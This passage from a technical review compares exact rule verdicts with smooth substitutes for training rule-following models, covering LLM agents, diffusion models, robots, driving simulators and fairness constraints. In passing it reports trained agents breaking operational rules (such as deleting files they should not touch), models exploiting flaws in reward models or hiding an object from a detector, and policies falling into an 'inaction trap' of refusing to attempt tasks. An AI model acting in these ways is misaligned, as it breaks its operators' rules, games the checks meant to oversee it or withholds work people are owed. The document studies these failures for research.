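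In the earlier left-or-right example, the noise was 1.5 for left and 0.25 for right. The factors are then 0.78 and 0.22, so a correct answer reinforces both options, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces only the option picked. The update to both options is noisier: with a 30% chance of going left, the score function for the policy's log-odds has a variance of 0.58, compared with 0.21 for a plain discrete choice.

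Zheng and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. On a single attempt, the gain over ordinary GRPO was only 0.13 percentage points. It was 2.19 points when a model had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. Training took two to three times as long, mainly because generating soft rollouts was slower. One model's answers became much shorter, averaging about 700 tokens instead of 5,300, but the other two models wrote slightly longer ones.

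The method worked only within narrow limits. Zheng and colleagues blended at most five tokens, kept only the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability, and used a Gumbel temperature of 0.1. Training collapsed when they raised the temperature to 0.25 or removed the 95% limit, and in both cases the model had drifted further from its original version. They attribute the collapses to blends that fall outside the range of inputs the model learned to process in its original training. They infer this from the drift, but they also checked for a known numerical fault that causes similar collapses and found no sign of it.

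These limits would also constrain a pathwise gradient. At a temperature of 0.1, most of that gradient would come from the few steps where two tokens are nearly tied. Raising the temperature would spread the gradient more evenly across steps, but that change made training collapse. The score-function update avoids this problem because it never differentiates the blend.

### Penalising the step that broke the rule

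Many language models now work as agents that run commands or make phone calls, and their rules often concern how they do a task. Calling a customer outside business hours may help settle a dispute, so a reward for settling it cannot teach the agent to wait. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a penalty for steps that break these rules.

A rule program checks each action against the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to that action's tokens. If the action meets an obligation, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account, its tokens receive a credit. Li and Shi normalise these signals separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other. They also add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules.

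The penalty identifies which of several hundred tokens are at fault. It can also provide a training signal in silent groups, whose rollouts all earn the same outcome reward. If four attempts to fix a bug all fail but one of them deleted files it should not have touched, the penalty lowers that attempt's reward below the others', so the model learns from the group.

On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on outcomes alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less. Its success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2%, a difference within the variation between the five training runs. Because success was so low under both methods, the result is weak evidence about whether a capable agent would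 keep its skill. Results were more encouraging on Li and Shi's simpler simulated tasks, where agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode, and the full method removed almost all violations while success stayed high.

Credit for partial progress saved rollouts too. On a chain of file operations, 65% of updates with outcome-only GRPO came from silent groups in which every attempt failed. With DAPO the share was still 54%, and the method generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. Step-by-step credits cut the share to 8% with no extra sampling. Like a smooth substitute, this graded score rates some failures higher than others. Li and Shi never differentiate it, which suggests that some of the benefit of relaxation comes from the graded score and not from the pathwise gradient.

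Graded credit works only if some attempts get further than others. In software repair, Li and Shi scored 156 rollouts by the share of hidden tests passed, and every one scored zero. In another task, the agent had to request access before writing to a protected file, and without access the write silently did nothing. No method based on rewards alone discovered the need to request access, but a single demonstration taught it.

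Training time can depend on the speed of the rule checker as well as the number of rollouts. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving runs, the GPU generated each step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the proof checker, which ran on a CPU. The GPU was busy less than 10% of the time. Running more checkers in parallel would have saved far more time than reducing the compute needed for each gradient.

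### Would a relaxed penalty avoid the inaction trap?

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and penalised every step that Lean rejected. When they removed the outcome reward and kept only this penalty, success fell to essentially zero in all three independent training runs. They call this the inaction trap, because the surest way to avoid a rejected step is not to attempt a proof. Adding a credit for progress, still without an outcome reward, prevented this failure in one of three runs.

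A relaxed penalty would not have kept the agent from becoming inactive, because the objective itself penalizes attempts. Suppose the agent makes an attempt with probability a, and an attempt breaks the rule with probability v. The violation rate is a · v, and its derivative with respect to a is v. As long as v is above zero, training lowers a, and a less noisy gradient would only make the agent inactive sooner.

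Relaxation can strengthen the pull, because a smooth loss also penalises compliant behaviour. For the robot at a mean distance of 0.9 m, the violation rate is 2.3%, but the smooth loss with t = 0.15 m averages 7.9%. If the robot could choose to stay at its base, the smooth loss would push it to do so more than three times as hard as the violation rate would. At 1.05 m the averages are 0.13% and 1.7%, so the ratio grows to about 13 as the robot becomes more careful.

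An outcome reward can make attempting the task worthwhile despite the penalty. If an attempt succeeds with probability s and earns 1 for success, and the penalty has weight λ, attempting is worth a · (s − λv), so training favours action as long as λ is below s/v. With a 10% success rate, the robot's trainer can set λ as high as about 4.4 under the exact rule before staying at base becomes the better option. With the smooth loss in place of v, the limit is about 1.3, so a trainer who relaxes a penalty may have to reduce its weight.

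Li and Shi tested another possible substitute, a learned judge, as a reward. The judge was the same language model as the agent. It caught every violation that the rule program caught, and about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Using the exact rule as a penalty brought violations down to 0.38 per episode, while the judge left them at 0.94. The exact-rule runs varied widely, and the experiment used a small model and three seeds. Still, the judge's failure despite its accuracy is a reason to keep an exact checker where one exists.

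### Temporal-logic rules as a differentiable automaton

Some rules about sequences are simple enough to smooth without a learned judge. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences, such as "always avoid bombs and eventually reach a goal". Standard software turns such a rule into an automaton, which moves between a few states as events occur. For "always avoid bombs", the automaton starts in a safe state and moves permanently to a failed state at the first bomb.

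The differentiable version tracks a probability for each state and updates the probabilities by matrix multiplication. If a blended trajectory gives bombs a weight of 2% at each of 20 steps, the probability of still being in the safe state at the end is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability's average over samples, so its gradient acts to lower the bomb weight at all 20 steps. Under the exact rule, there would be no violation if the agent's actual moves avoided the bombs.

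Ansarifard and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to imitate stored trajectories in ColourBomb, a small grid world with walls, bombs and goals. The models also generated complete trajectories through Gumbel-Softmax, and gradients from the automaton's loss flowed back through these samples. The method needed no new rollouts in the environment, which helps when violations are dangerous. But the loss is computed on trajectories that the model generates, so if the model mispredicts the effect of a move, the loss may be low for a path that hits a bomb in the real grid.

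The loss had a weight α, and imitation had the remaining weight 1 − α. The best results were:

| Model | Rule | Satisfied without the logic loss | Satisfied with it | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs | 0% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs | 35.3% | 49.9% | 0.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.1 |

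The Decision Transformer's perfect scores depended on the weight α. At 0.4 or below, it hit a bomb every time, just as it did without the loss. At 0.6, it avoided all bombs but never reached a goal, even when the rule required one. This looks like the inaction trap again, here with a relaxed rule and a pathwise gradient. The model both avoided bombs and reached the goal only at 0.8. The Trajectory Transformer's small gain on the combined rule came almost entirely from reaching the goal more often, and its bomb rate stayed at about 65%.

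Ansarifard and colleagues compare their method only with the same models trained without the logic loss. They could easily have defined a score-function baseline, because their method approximates the average of exact yes-or-no verdicts on sampled trajectories. They measure return, rule satisfaction, goals reached and bombs hit, but not the samples or compute used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a differentiable automaton can train a sequence model, but not that it needs fewer samples or less compute than REINFORCE with the exact automaton.

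### Images: a chain that derivatives can follow

Researchers have compared the two gradients more directly on images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often 50, until an image remains. Each step draws from a normal distribution, as the robot does when it chooses a distance, so the pathwise gradient needs no blended tokens. Many image rewards also have derivatives because they are neural networks, such as those that predict how people would rate a picture.

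Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action and trains with REINFORCE or PPO, so it needs only the reward's value. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, backpropagate the reward's gradient through the denoising steps. ReFL does this through one step, DRaFT through a fixed number of final steps, and AlignProp through a random number of steps.

Memory was the main obstacle to backpropagating through all the denoising steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp, reports that training one denoising step of Stable Diffusion with a single image takes about 20 GB, and backpropagating through 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Training only small added matrices, with 800,000 parameters in place of 800 million, cut this to about 500 GB. Storing only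 some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest cut it to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU. The recomputation doubled the computation for each training step, but training needed fewer steps.

DDPO avoids backpropagating through the whole denoising chain, because each step has its own log-probability and the trainer can differentiate the steps one at a time. It has other memory requirements, however. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that PPO fine-tuning holds three models in memory at once, including the model in training and a fixed reference copy. Plain REINFORCE needs less memory. LOOP, proposed in the same work, combines REINFORCE with PPO's clipping and a baseline computed from several rollouts per prompt.

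### How many reward queries backpropagation saves

DDPO needs many images to train. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, repeats the DRaFT work's finding that DDPO is less sample-efficient because it does not use the reward's gradient. According to *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026), part of the problem is that the reward arrives only with the finished image, so the trainer has to spread one number over all the denoising steps. This raises the gradient's variance and slows learning. Reward backpropagation has its own instability, which *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes to noise in long chains of derivatives.

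*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches using the same number of reward queries. It treated a predictor of aesthetic quality as a black box that returned only scores. PPO trained on those scores directly. The other methods used them to fit a differentiable approximation of the predictor and then followed its gradient, much as a trainer could fit a classifier to a rule checker's verdicts. All the methods penalised drift from the original model.

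| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to the prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap (backpropagation) | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB (backpropagation) | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap (one-step gradient) | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

For the same number of queries, the pathwise methods reached clearly higher scores. This test is more useful for rule-following than one where the reward comes with a gradient, because a real checker usually returns only a verdict. But the aesthetic score is graded, and a yes-or-no checker would return less information per query, so the imitation would take more queries to fit.

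SQDF, Kang and colleagues' method, also avoids backpropagating through the long chain of denoising steps. A second network predicts the finished image from a partly denoised one in one step, and the reward's gradient runs back through that prediction and a single denoising step. SQDF gives less weight to the early steps, where the prediction is less reliable and each step has less influence on the final image. When Kang and colleagues replaced the one-step prediction with four ordinary denoising steps, training became unstable, which they attribute to high variance in the gradients.

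### Over-optimisation with both gradients

A high reward is of little use if the images get worse in ways the reward does not measure. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 steps, their model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. They prevented this by choosing at random, for each update, how many steps to backpropagate through.

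The 2025 results show the problem more broadly. When Kang and colleagues let the methods use the aesthetic predictor's gradient, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their images matched the prompts less well and became much more alike. *Do Less, Achieve More* likewise reports that backpropagating the reward makes such over-optimisation worse. But DDPO failed to reach a comparable aesthetic score, and its images also lost diversity quickly. In the equal-budget test above, PPO's images matched their prompts about as badly as those from the two SEIKO versions, and they scored lower.

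Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, give further evidence that score-function training can raise the target score while other qualities get worse. When they used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a model of human preferences, the preference score rose from 0.237 to 0.268, but diversity fell by 27% and a separate measure of how well images match their prompts fell slightly. Another preference model also rated the new images higher, so some of the improvement was probably real. One version of their own method, also a form of policy gradient, raised the preference score further but reduced diversity further too.

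These methods exploit a flaw in the reward model, and they reach it sooner with a better gradient. SQDF used the reward's gradient throughout, but it kept its images diverse and faithful to their prompts by limiting how the model could change. Without the lower weight on early steps, SQDF eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but its images became sharply less diverse and less faithful to their prompts.

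A rule about images, such as "never show a company logo", would bring back the yes-or-no problem. DDPO could use a detector's yes-or-no output directly. Backpropagation would need the detector's confidence, which is smooth, and could then lower that confidence by disguising a logo instead of removing it. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a model on a similar reward, which led it to leave books out of its pictures even when the prompt asked for "fruits and books". To tell whether training has removed an object or only hidden it from the detector, a trainer would need people, or a second detector not used in training, to check the images.

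## Distance and collision rules: which route obeys them better?

A robot trained only to avoid violations would stay as far from people as it could. In practice wide passes mean longer routes, so the trainer has to weigh distance against violations. Suppose each extra metre of distance costs 1 and each violation of the 0.6 m rule costs 10. With the exact rule, the average cost is μ + 10ρ(μ), and the best mean distance is the point where one more centimetre costs as much as the violations it prevents. A smooth loss moves that point:

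| Training loss | Best mean distance | Actual violation rate there | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.98 m | 0.52% | 1.036 |
| Substitute, t = 0.05 m | 1.00 m | 0.37% | 1.039 |
| Substitute, t = 0.15 m | 1.11 m | 0.03% | 1.117 |

The sharper substitute does almost no harm, but the smoother one makes the robot overcautious. It adds 13 cm to every pass to prevent about five violations per thousand passes. The added distance brings a penalty of 0.13, while preventing the violations is worth only 0.05.

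The trainer could bring the robot back to 0.98 m by lowering the weight on the smooth loss from 10 to 2.7, but that weight is right for only one level of noise. Where the robot steers more precisely, with σ = 0.10 m, the best distance is 0.87 m under the exact rule and 0.94 m under the reweighted substitute.

A smooth loss can also make the robot move too close to the person. If the penalty for a violation is only 0.5, a robot that starts at 0.9 m and trains on the exact rule settles at about 0.71 m. With the t = 0.15 substitute, the average violation penalty never changes by more than 0.94 per metre, which is less than the per-metre penalty for distance, so training moves the robot towards the person from any starting point.

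### A planner trained on collision verdicts

Experiments with a similar rule give some idea of how much this matters. In *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) started with a diffusion model that plans a path among pedestrians by removing noise from a random trajectory. The model had learned to reproduce recorded paths, without any information about collisions. They then fine-tuned it with DDPO, the score-function method already described for images.

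On the CrowdNav dataset, where one robot moves among five other agents, a program checked whether each planned path came within 0.6 m of another agent, whether it ended within 0.2 m of the goal, and whether its acceleration changed too abruptly for comfort. Each check had a yes-or-no result, and the reward weighted them 4, 5 and 1 respectively. On ETH-UCY, another pedestrian dataset, the collision distance was 0.2 m, the goal radius was 0.5 m, and there was no comfort term.

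The main comparison was with gradient guidance, which leaves the trained planner unchanged. As the planner removes noise from a path, guidance uses the gradient of a smooth collision cost to push the path away from other agents. Another comparison was with a game-theoretic planner trained with a smooth collision cost and adversarial predictions of how the other agents would move.

| Method | CrowdNav: collision rate | CrowdNav: goals reached | ETH-UCY: collision rate | ETH-UCY: goals reached |
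|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion planner | 0.0628 | 0.3540 | 0.0965 | 0.3635 |
| With gradient guidance | 0.0562 | 0.3656 | 0.0906 | 0.3368 |
| Game-theoretic planner | 0.0276 | 0.4418 | 0.0906 | 0.3353 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no rewards | 0.0150 | 0.4931 | 0.0879 | 0.3910 |

On CrowdNav, fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the collisions. On ETH-UCY it removed only 9%, leaving a collision rate 0.27 percentage points lower than guidance did. Lee and colleagues give no error bars. Even with 10,000 independent test cases per method, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.4 points between two rates of this size.

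The paper does not explain why the gain on ETH-UCY was so small. The batch size may have contributed, since each batch held only 8 samples, compared with 128 on CrowdNav, which probably made the gradient estimates much noisier. Testing on a location that was absent from the training data may also have reduced the gain.

### Exact and smooth rewards with the same estimator

The comparison with guidance changes two things at once, because guidance uses a smooth cost and also involves no further training. A separate experiment on CrowdNav isolates the reward. Lee and colleagues trained the planner on either the smooth collision cost or the collision verdict, and used the same policy gradient for both. They never differentiated the smooth cost in this experiment, so it tests the choice of reward and not the choice of gradient estimator. They ran each version with a fixed threshold and with one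 that moved during training:

| Reward | Collision rate, fixed threshold | Collision rate, moving threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth collision cost | 0.0216 | 0.0179 |
| Collision verdict | 0.0232 | 0.0146 |

The exact rule did worse than the smooth cost when the threshold was fixed, and better only when the threshold moved. Both differences are small, and with 10,000 independent test cases, chance would typically account for about 0.2 percentage points.

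The smooth cost lowered the collision rate to 0.0179 when used as a training reward, but only to 0.0562 when used to guide an unchanged planner. Most of the gap between guidance and the fine-tuned planner therefore comes from training, and little of it from using the exact rule.

The planner did not need a collision reward to avoid collisions. When Lee and colleagues rewarded it only for reaching the goal, its collision rate was also 0.0146, and it reached more goals than the planner trained on collision verdicts (0.4987 against 0.4493). A reward for staying close to the recorded path gave a collision rate of 0.0171, lower than the rate with the smooth collision cost. The goal reward brings the end of the path closer to the end of the recorded one, which reduces collisions. CrowdNav is therefore a weak test for rules that the recorded behaviour does not already follow.

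With a fixed threshold, the planner reached its goal about equally often under the smooth cost (0.431) and the exact rule (0.430), so the overcaution in the robot example does not appear here.

### What the moving threshold does to exactness

Lee and colleagues use a method they call dynamic thresholding to avoid batches in which nearly every path receives the same reward. For each batch, the method starts from the usual threshold and moves it in shrinking steps until about half the paths earn the reward or it reaches a step limit.

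For the robot at a mean distance of 0.9 m, this would move the threshold from 0.6 m to 0.9 m. Half the passes then count as violations, and the slope of the violation rate is −2.66 per metre instead of −0.36. With a baseline of 0.5, estimating that slope with a 10% standard error takes about 57 passes instead of 4,400. This reduction is consistent with the better results with a moving threshold.

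However, the score function now estimates the gradient for a different rule, "stay at least 0.9 m away". When the robot widens its passes to 1.05 m, the threshold also moves to 1.05 m and the slope is still −2.66. With a weight of 10 on violations, the outward push is always 26.6 per metre, against a distance penalty of 1, so the robot never settles at a fixed distance. The planner in the experiment also had a reward for reaching its goal, which can keep it from moving further out, and the limit on the number of steps may stop the threshold from moving all the way.

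A moving threshold can also weaken the training signal from the violations that matter most. Suppose 90% of encounters are in an open hall, where the robot passes at 1.2 m on average, and 10% are in a corridor, where it passes at 0.65 m on average and breaks the 0.6 m rule 37% of the time. The median passing distance is 1.18 m, so the threshold moves there. Almost every corridor pass now counts as a violation, whether the robot keeps 0.5 m away or 0.8 m. The gradient for corridor behaviour becomes nearly 500 times weaker than under the exact rule, and training mostly widens passes in the hall, where the robot already complied.

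The training signal is still a yes-or-no verdict, but it matches the exact rule only when the threshold stays at 0.6 m. The fixed-threshold run is therefore the fair test of that rule, and it had the highest collision rate of the four. When Lee and colleagues varied the goal radius, training with the evaluation radius of 0.2 m also gave the worst result, and stricter radii worked better. A trainer who wants frequent verdicts early on could return the collision threshold to 0.6 m before training ends, much as others lower a temperature.

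### Imitation through the dynamics, infractions through PPO

The earlier *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used each gradient for the task that suited it. It trained simulated cars to drive like people without crashing or leaving the road. The imitation loss was the distance between a car's simulated and recorded positions, which is smooth. The simple equations that computed each car's next position, heading and speed from its acceleration and steering are also differentiable, so a pathwise gradient could run back through the whole drive. For infractions, a program gave a reward of −1 if two cars' outlines overlapped or a car had left the road, and PPO trained the cars on that reward.

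They used recordings of ordinary highway traffic and simulated rare events, such as sudden cut-ins, that safety engineers had designed:

| Training | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, rare events | Distance from recorded position after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 12.1% | 5.0 m |
| PPO only | 0.23% | 4.3% | 56.9 m |
| Both | 0.38% | 3.6% | 5.2 m |

On 84 further scenarios of types absent from training, the combined method reduced the collision rate from 11.8% (±2.1 points) to 5.0% (±1.4 points).

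The cars trained with PPO alone were far more overcautious than the robot trained with a smooth loss. Almost all of their 57 m error was along the direction of travel, because they braked to avoid infractions. Their penalty used the exact rule, but nothing in the reward encouraged them to keep moving. An exact rule therefore does not prevent overcaution when the rest of the objective omits the agent's goal.

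Much of the improvement came from the training scenarios. When Zhang and colleagues used both losses but trained only on ordinary traffic, cars still collided in 9.6% of rare-event cases. Adding the simulated events to training reduced this to 3.6%. Those events had no human driving to imitate, so only the infraction penalty applied to them.

The gradient of a smooth collision cost could also have passed back through the same equations of motion. Those equations don't model physical contact, so they avoid the jumps that made pathwise gradients misleading in the contact experiments. But Zhang and colleagues did not try a smooth collision cost, so their results don't directly compare the two routes on the collision rule.

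Their penalty also differed from the plain violation rate because they discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.79 for every half-second step, so a collision five seconds away counted for only about 9% as much as an immediate one. An infraction ended the simulation, so each car incurred the penalty at most once per run, which matches the whole-rollout definition of a violation.

A year later, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), a team from UCLA and Waymo, used the score function for both parts. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, they combined the distance from the recorded path with a yes-or-no collision penalty and trained on the sum with REINFORCE. They chose REINFORCE over backpropagation through time because it works with yes-or-no penalties and models with discrete outputs. Their model picks each acceleration from a 13-by-13 grid, so a pathwise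 gradient would have required relaxing the action as well as the rule.

### Self-play on plain penalties

The exact rule can also work without imitation if simulation takes little enough compute. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), one policy controls every car in a scene and learns by driving among copies of itself. Each car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. All three terms are plain indicators, and the training algorithm is PPO.

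Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small network of about 50,000 parameters on 10,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The cars took 2 billion steps in 24 hours on one GPU. On 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding cars that start next to their goals and hardly need to move, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

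Violations are rare, but the simulation is large enough to produce many of them. Each drive lasts at most 91 steps, so 2 billion steps amount to at least 22 million drives. Even if the cars had collided in only 0.5% of drives throughout training, there would have been about 110,000 collisions, roughly a thousand times as many as the passing robot needs for one accurate gradient.

The remaining failures have more to do with the reward than with the gradient. About 9% of the test scenes still contained at least one failure, and some of the worst occurred when cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others before time ran out. The reward weights may encourage this, because a car that reaches its goal after one collision still gains 0.25. Cars could also incur several penalties in one run, so the objective counted separate infractions rather than measuring whether the whole drive was free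 of them.

The cars did worse in unusual situations. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of cars reached them and 10% collided. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes raised the success rate to 100%. The experiment included no cars trained on a smooth collision cost, so it shows that exact penalties can work well at this scale but not that they work better than a smooth cost.

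### Fine-tuning traffic models

Traffic models that learn from recordings drive more like people, but they collide more often. Two recent projects used policy gradients to fine-tune one such model, SMART, which predicts each road user's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Their main reward was Waymo's realism score, which measures how well simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in speeds, gaps between vehicles, collisions and other features.

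*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) trains with REINFORCE and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The realism score applies to a set of simulated runs, so the method works out each run's contribution by recomputing the score without that run and comparing the result with the average over all such omissions. A run gets a positive reward if leaving it out lowers the score by more than average.

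Ahmadi and colleagues compared this reward with direct penalties for collisions and for leaving the road:

| Reward | Collisions | Off-road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.67% | 15.14% | 0.7769 |
| Collision and off-road penalties | 4.51% | 13.95% | 0.7769 |
| The same penalties plus distance from the recorded path | 4.93% | 14.73% | 0.7788 |
| Realism score | 4.53% | 14.71% | 0.7818 |

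Direct penalties removed about a fifth of the collisions but did not make the traffic more realistic, and on the full validation set of about 44,000 scenes they made it slightly less realistic. Training on the realism score reduced collisions by almost as much, which is less surprising given that collision and off-road checks each make up a quarter of the score. All the training runs used a policy gradient, so this experiment compares rewards, as the CrowdNav one did, and does not test pathwise gradients.

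Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, placed a round of policy-gradient training between two rounds of supervised training. Their complete procedure raised the collision part of the realism score from 0.9702 to 0.9709. This part measures how well simulated collision frequencies match the recordings, so it does not measure how many collisions the training prevented.

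Pei and colleagues also compared several score-function methods on 2% of the validation scenes. PPO lowered the overall realism score from 0.7734 to 0.7611, and GRPO lowered it to 0.7701. Their own method, which subtracts a fixed baseline of 0.77 from each reward, raised it to 0.7740. Changing the baseline to 0.76 or 0.78 gave slightly lower scores. A constant baseline cannot change the average gradient, so these differences must come from noise in training or testing, or from how noise affects the path of learning. They did not test a smooth collision loss either.

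### Planning through a learned collision classifier

The closest thing to a test of the pathwise gradient in driving comes from planning, where a car adjusts its actions during the drive without changing its policy. In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) used Waymax, a simulator with differentiable vehicle motion but yes-or-no flags for collisions and leaving the road. They trained a small neural network to predict these flags from the state of the scene. The gradient of the network's predicted probability runs back through the simulated motion to the car's acceleration and steering.

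The planner generates several possible futures with its policy controlling all the cars. It then improves the actions in each future with one gradient step and averages them, giving more weight to futures with lower predicted risk. In Nachkov and colleagues' formula, the simulator's exact flag multiplies the classifier's probability, so only moments with an actual violation contribute to the loss, and near misses have no effect.

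| Imagined futures | Gradient step | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with an off-road event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 13.80% | 7.81% |
| 1 | Yes | 13.46% | 7.37% |
| 4 | No | 6.18% | 6.41% |
| 4 | Yes | 5.05% | 6.38% |
| 8 | Yes | 4.42% | 7.62% |

The two runs with four futures directly test the gradient step, since they share the same policy, classifier and planning horizon. The gradient step removed 18% of the remaining collisions and made almost no difference to off-road events. The drop in collisions is probably more than noise, because the collision rate in a related tracking test varied by only about 0.08 percentage points between random seeds.

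Sampling four futures instead of one had a much larger effect, cutting collisions by more than half without any gradient. Nachkov and colleagues report no run in this test with eight futures and no gradient step, so it is unclear whether the gradient was the best use of the extra computation. They also did not score the futures with the exact flags alone, which a search without gradients could do.

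They also list a PPO-trained driver with a collision rate of 4.43%, almost the same as their best result, and an off-road rate of only 2.16%. But that driver received the full recorded route, whereas their planner received only the destination, so the comparison does not show which gradient is better.

### The experiment that is missing

In Lee and colleagues' CrowdNav runs, the reward changed but the estimator did not, and the exact rule had no advantage with a fixed threshold. In the planning test, adding a pathwise gradient to the same loss reduced collisions. In the earlier drone experiments, the pathwise method beat PPO on a graded cost. Together, these partial results favour a graded signal with derivatives when simulated experience is limited, but the self-play results show that plain verdicts can be enough when it is plentiful.

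A direct test would train one policy in three ways: on the exact verdict with a score function, on a smooth cost with a score function, and on the same smooth cost with a pathwise gradient. The pathwise gradient requires differentiable motion, which the driving simulators already have. All three would need the same computing budget and the same reward for progress.

The test would also have to compare collisions at equal progress. In the passing example, the t = 0.15 substitute has a violation rate of 0.03%, against 0.52% for the exact rule, so it would easily win on collisions alone. But it gets the lower rate by keeping the robot 13 cm further away, and a trainer could get the same result from the exact rule by raising the penalty for a violation.

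## Fairness between groups: does the substitute enforce the rule?

A single pass can break the 0.6 m rule, but a rule requiring equal acceptance rates compares two averages, so it can be checked only after the lender has decided on many applicants from both groups. This makes both gradients harder to use. A smooth substitute has to get the difference between the two rates right, and the score-function method can no longer score each decision by whether it breaks the rule.

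### Two definitions of a fair classifier

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which give each person a score and accept everyone whose score is above zero. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, use two measures of unfairness. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

gap = P(accept | group A) − P(accept | group B)

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference measured only among qualified people, such as applicants who would repay a loan. A rule usually caps the size of one of these gaps.

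Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 25 of 100 in group B. A lender who accepts exactly those 75 people has an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 25 points. If the lender rejected 25 of the creditworthy applicants in A, the demographic parity gap would fall to zero, but the equal opportunity gap would rise to 50 points.

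### How a linear substitute fails

Both gaps count yes-or-no decisions, so the classifier's scores can shift slightly without changing either one. The simplest substitute requires the two groups to have the same average score. Zafar and colleagues proposed one version in 2017, and Donini and colleagues proposed another in 2018. The constraint is convex, so with a suitable loss a trainer can reliably find the best model that satisfies it.

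Suppose the four people in group A score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the four in group B score −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so the substitute is perfectly satisfied. Yet the classifier accepts 25% of A and 75% of B. Adding the same number to every score changes who gets in, but the averages stay equal:

| Added to every score | Average score in both groups | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
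| −2 | −2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| +2 | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| +4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The true gap ranges from −50 to +25 points while the substitute stays at zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, for both versions of the linear substitute and any data, adding a constant to all scores leaves the substitute unchanged because the constant cancels out of the difference between groups.

A flexible model can also satisfy the substitute without changing any decisions. If A's accepted applicant had scored 1, A's average would have been −0.5. Raising that score to 3 would make the two groups' averages equal, but the applicant was already accepted. Lohaus and colleagues saw signs of this on Adult, a set of US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Tightening the limit on the substitute had no effect on the true gap unless they also penalised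 complex models heavily.

### The gaps that Lohaus and colleagues measured

Lohaus and colleagues compared the linear substitutes with their own method, SearchFair, on six datasets. SearchFair also trains on a convex substitute, but it uses the exact gap to set the substitute's weight. With a weight of 0 the trained model favours one group, and with a large enough weight it favours the other. They prove that, under mild conditions, the exact gap changes continuously in between, so some weight makes it zero. SearchFair finds that weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible weights. At each of ten steps, it runs a full training and counts actual acceptances.

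The table shows their results for demographic parity between men and women. The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph from 38 listed attributes. The models are linear for CelebA and more flexible for Adult.

| Training | CelebA: difference in scores | CelebA: true gap | CelebA: error | Adult: difference in scores | Adult: true gap | Adult: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
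| No fairness constraint | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% | 0.52 | 21 points | 18% |
| Linear substitute (2017) | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% | 0.02 | 20 points | 18% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% | 0.02 | 1 point | 24% |

On CelebA, the linear substitute almost eliminated the difference in scores between groups but left most of the true gap. The fair model has a large difference in scores, so a trainer who used the substitute to require a small one would have rejected that model.

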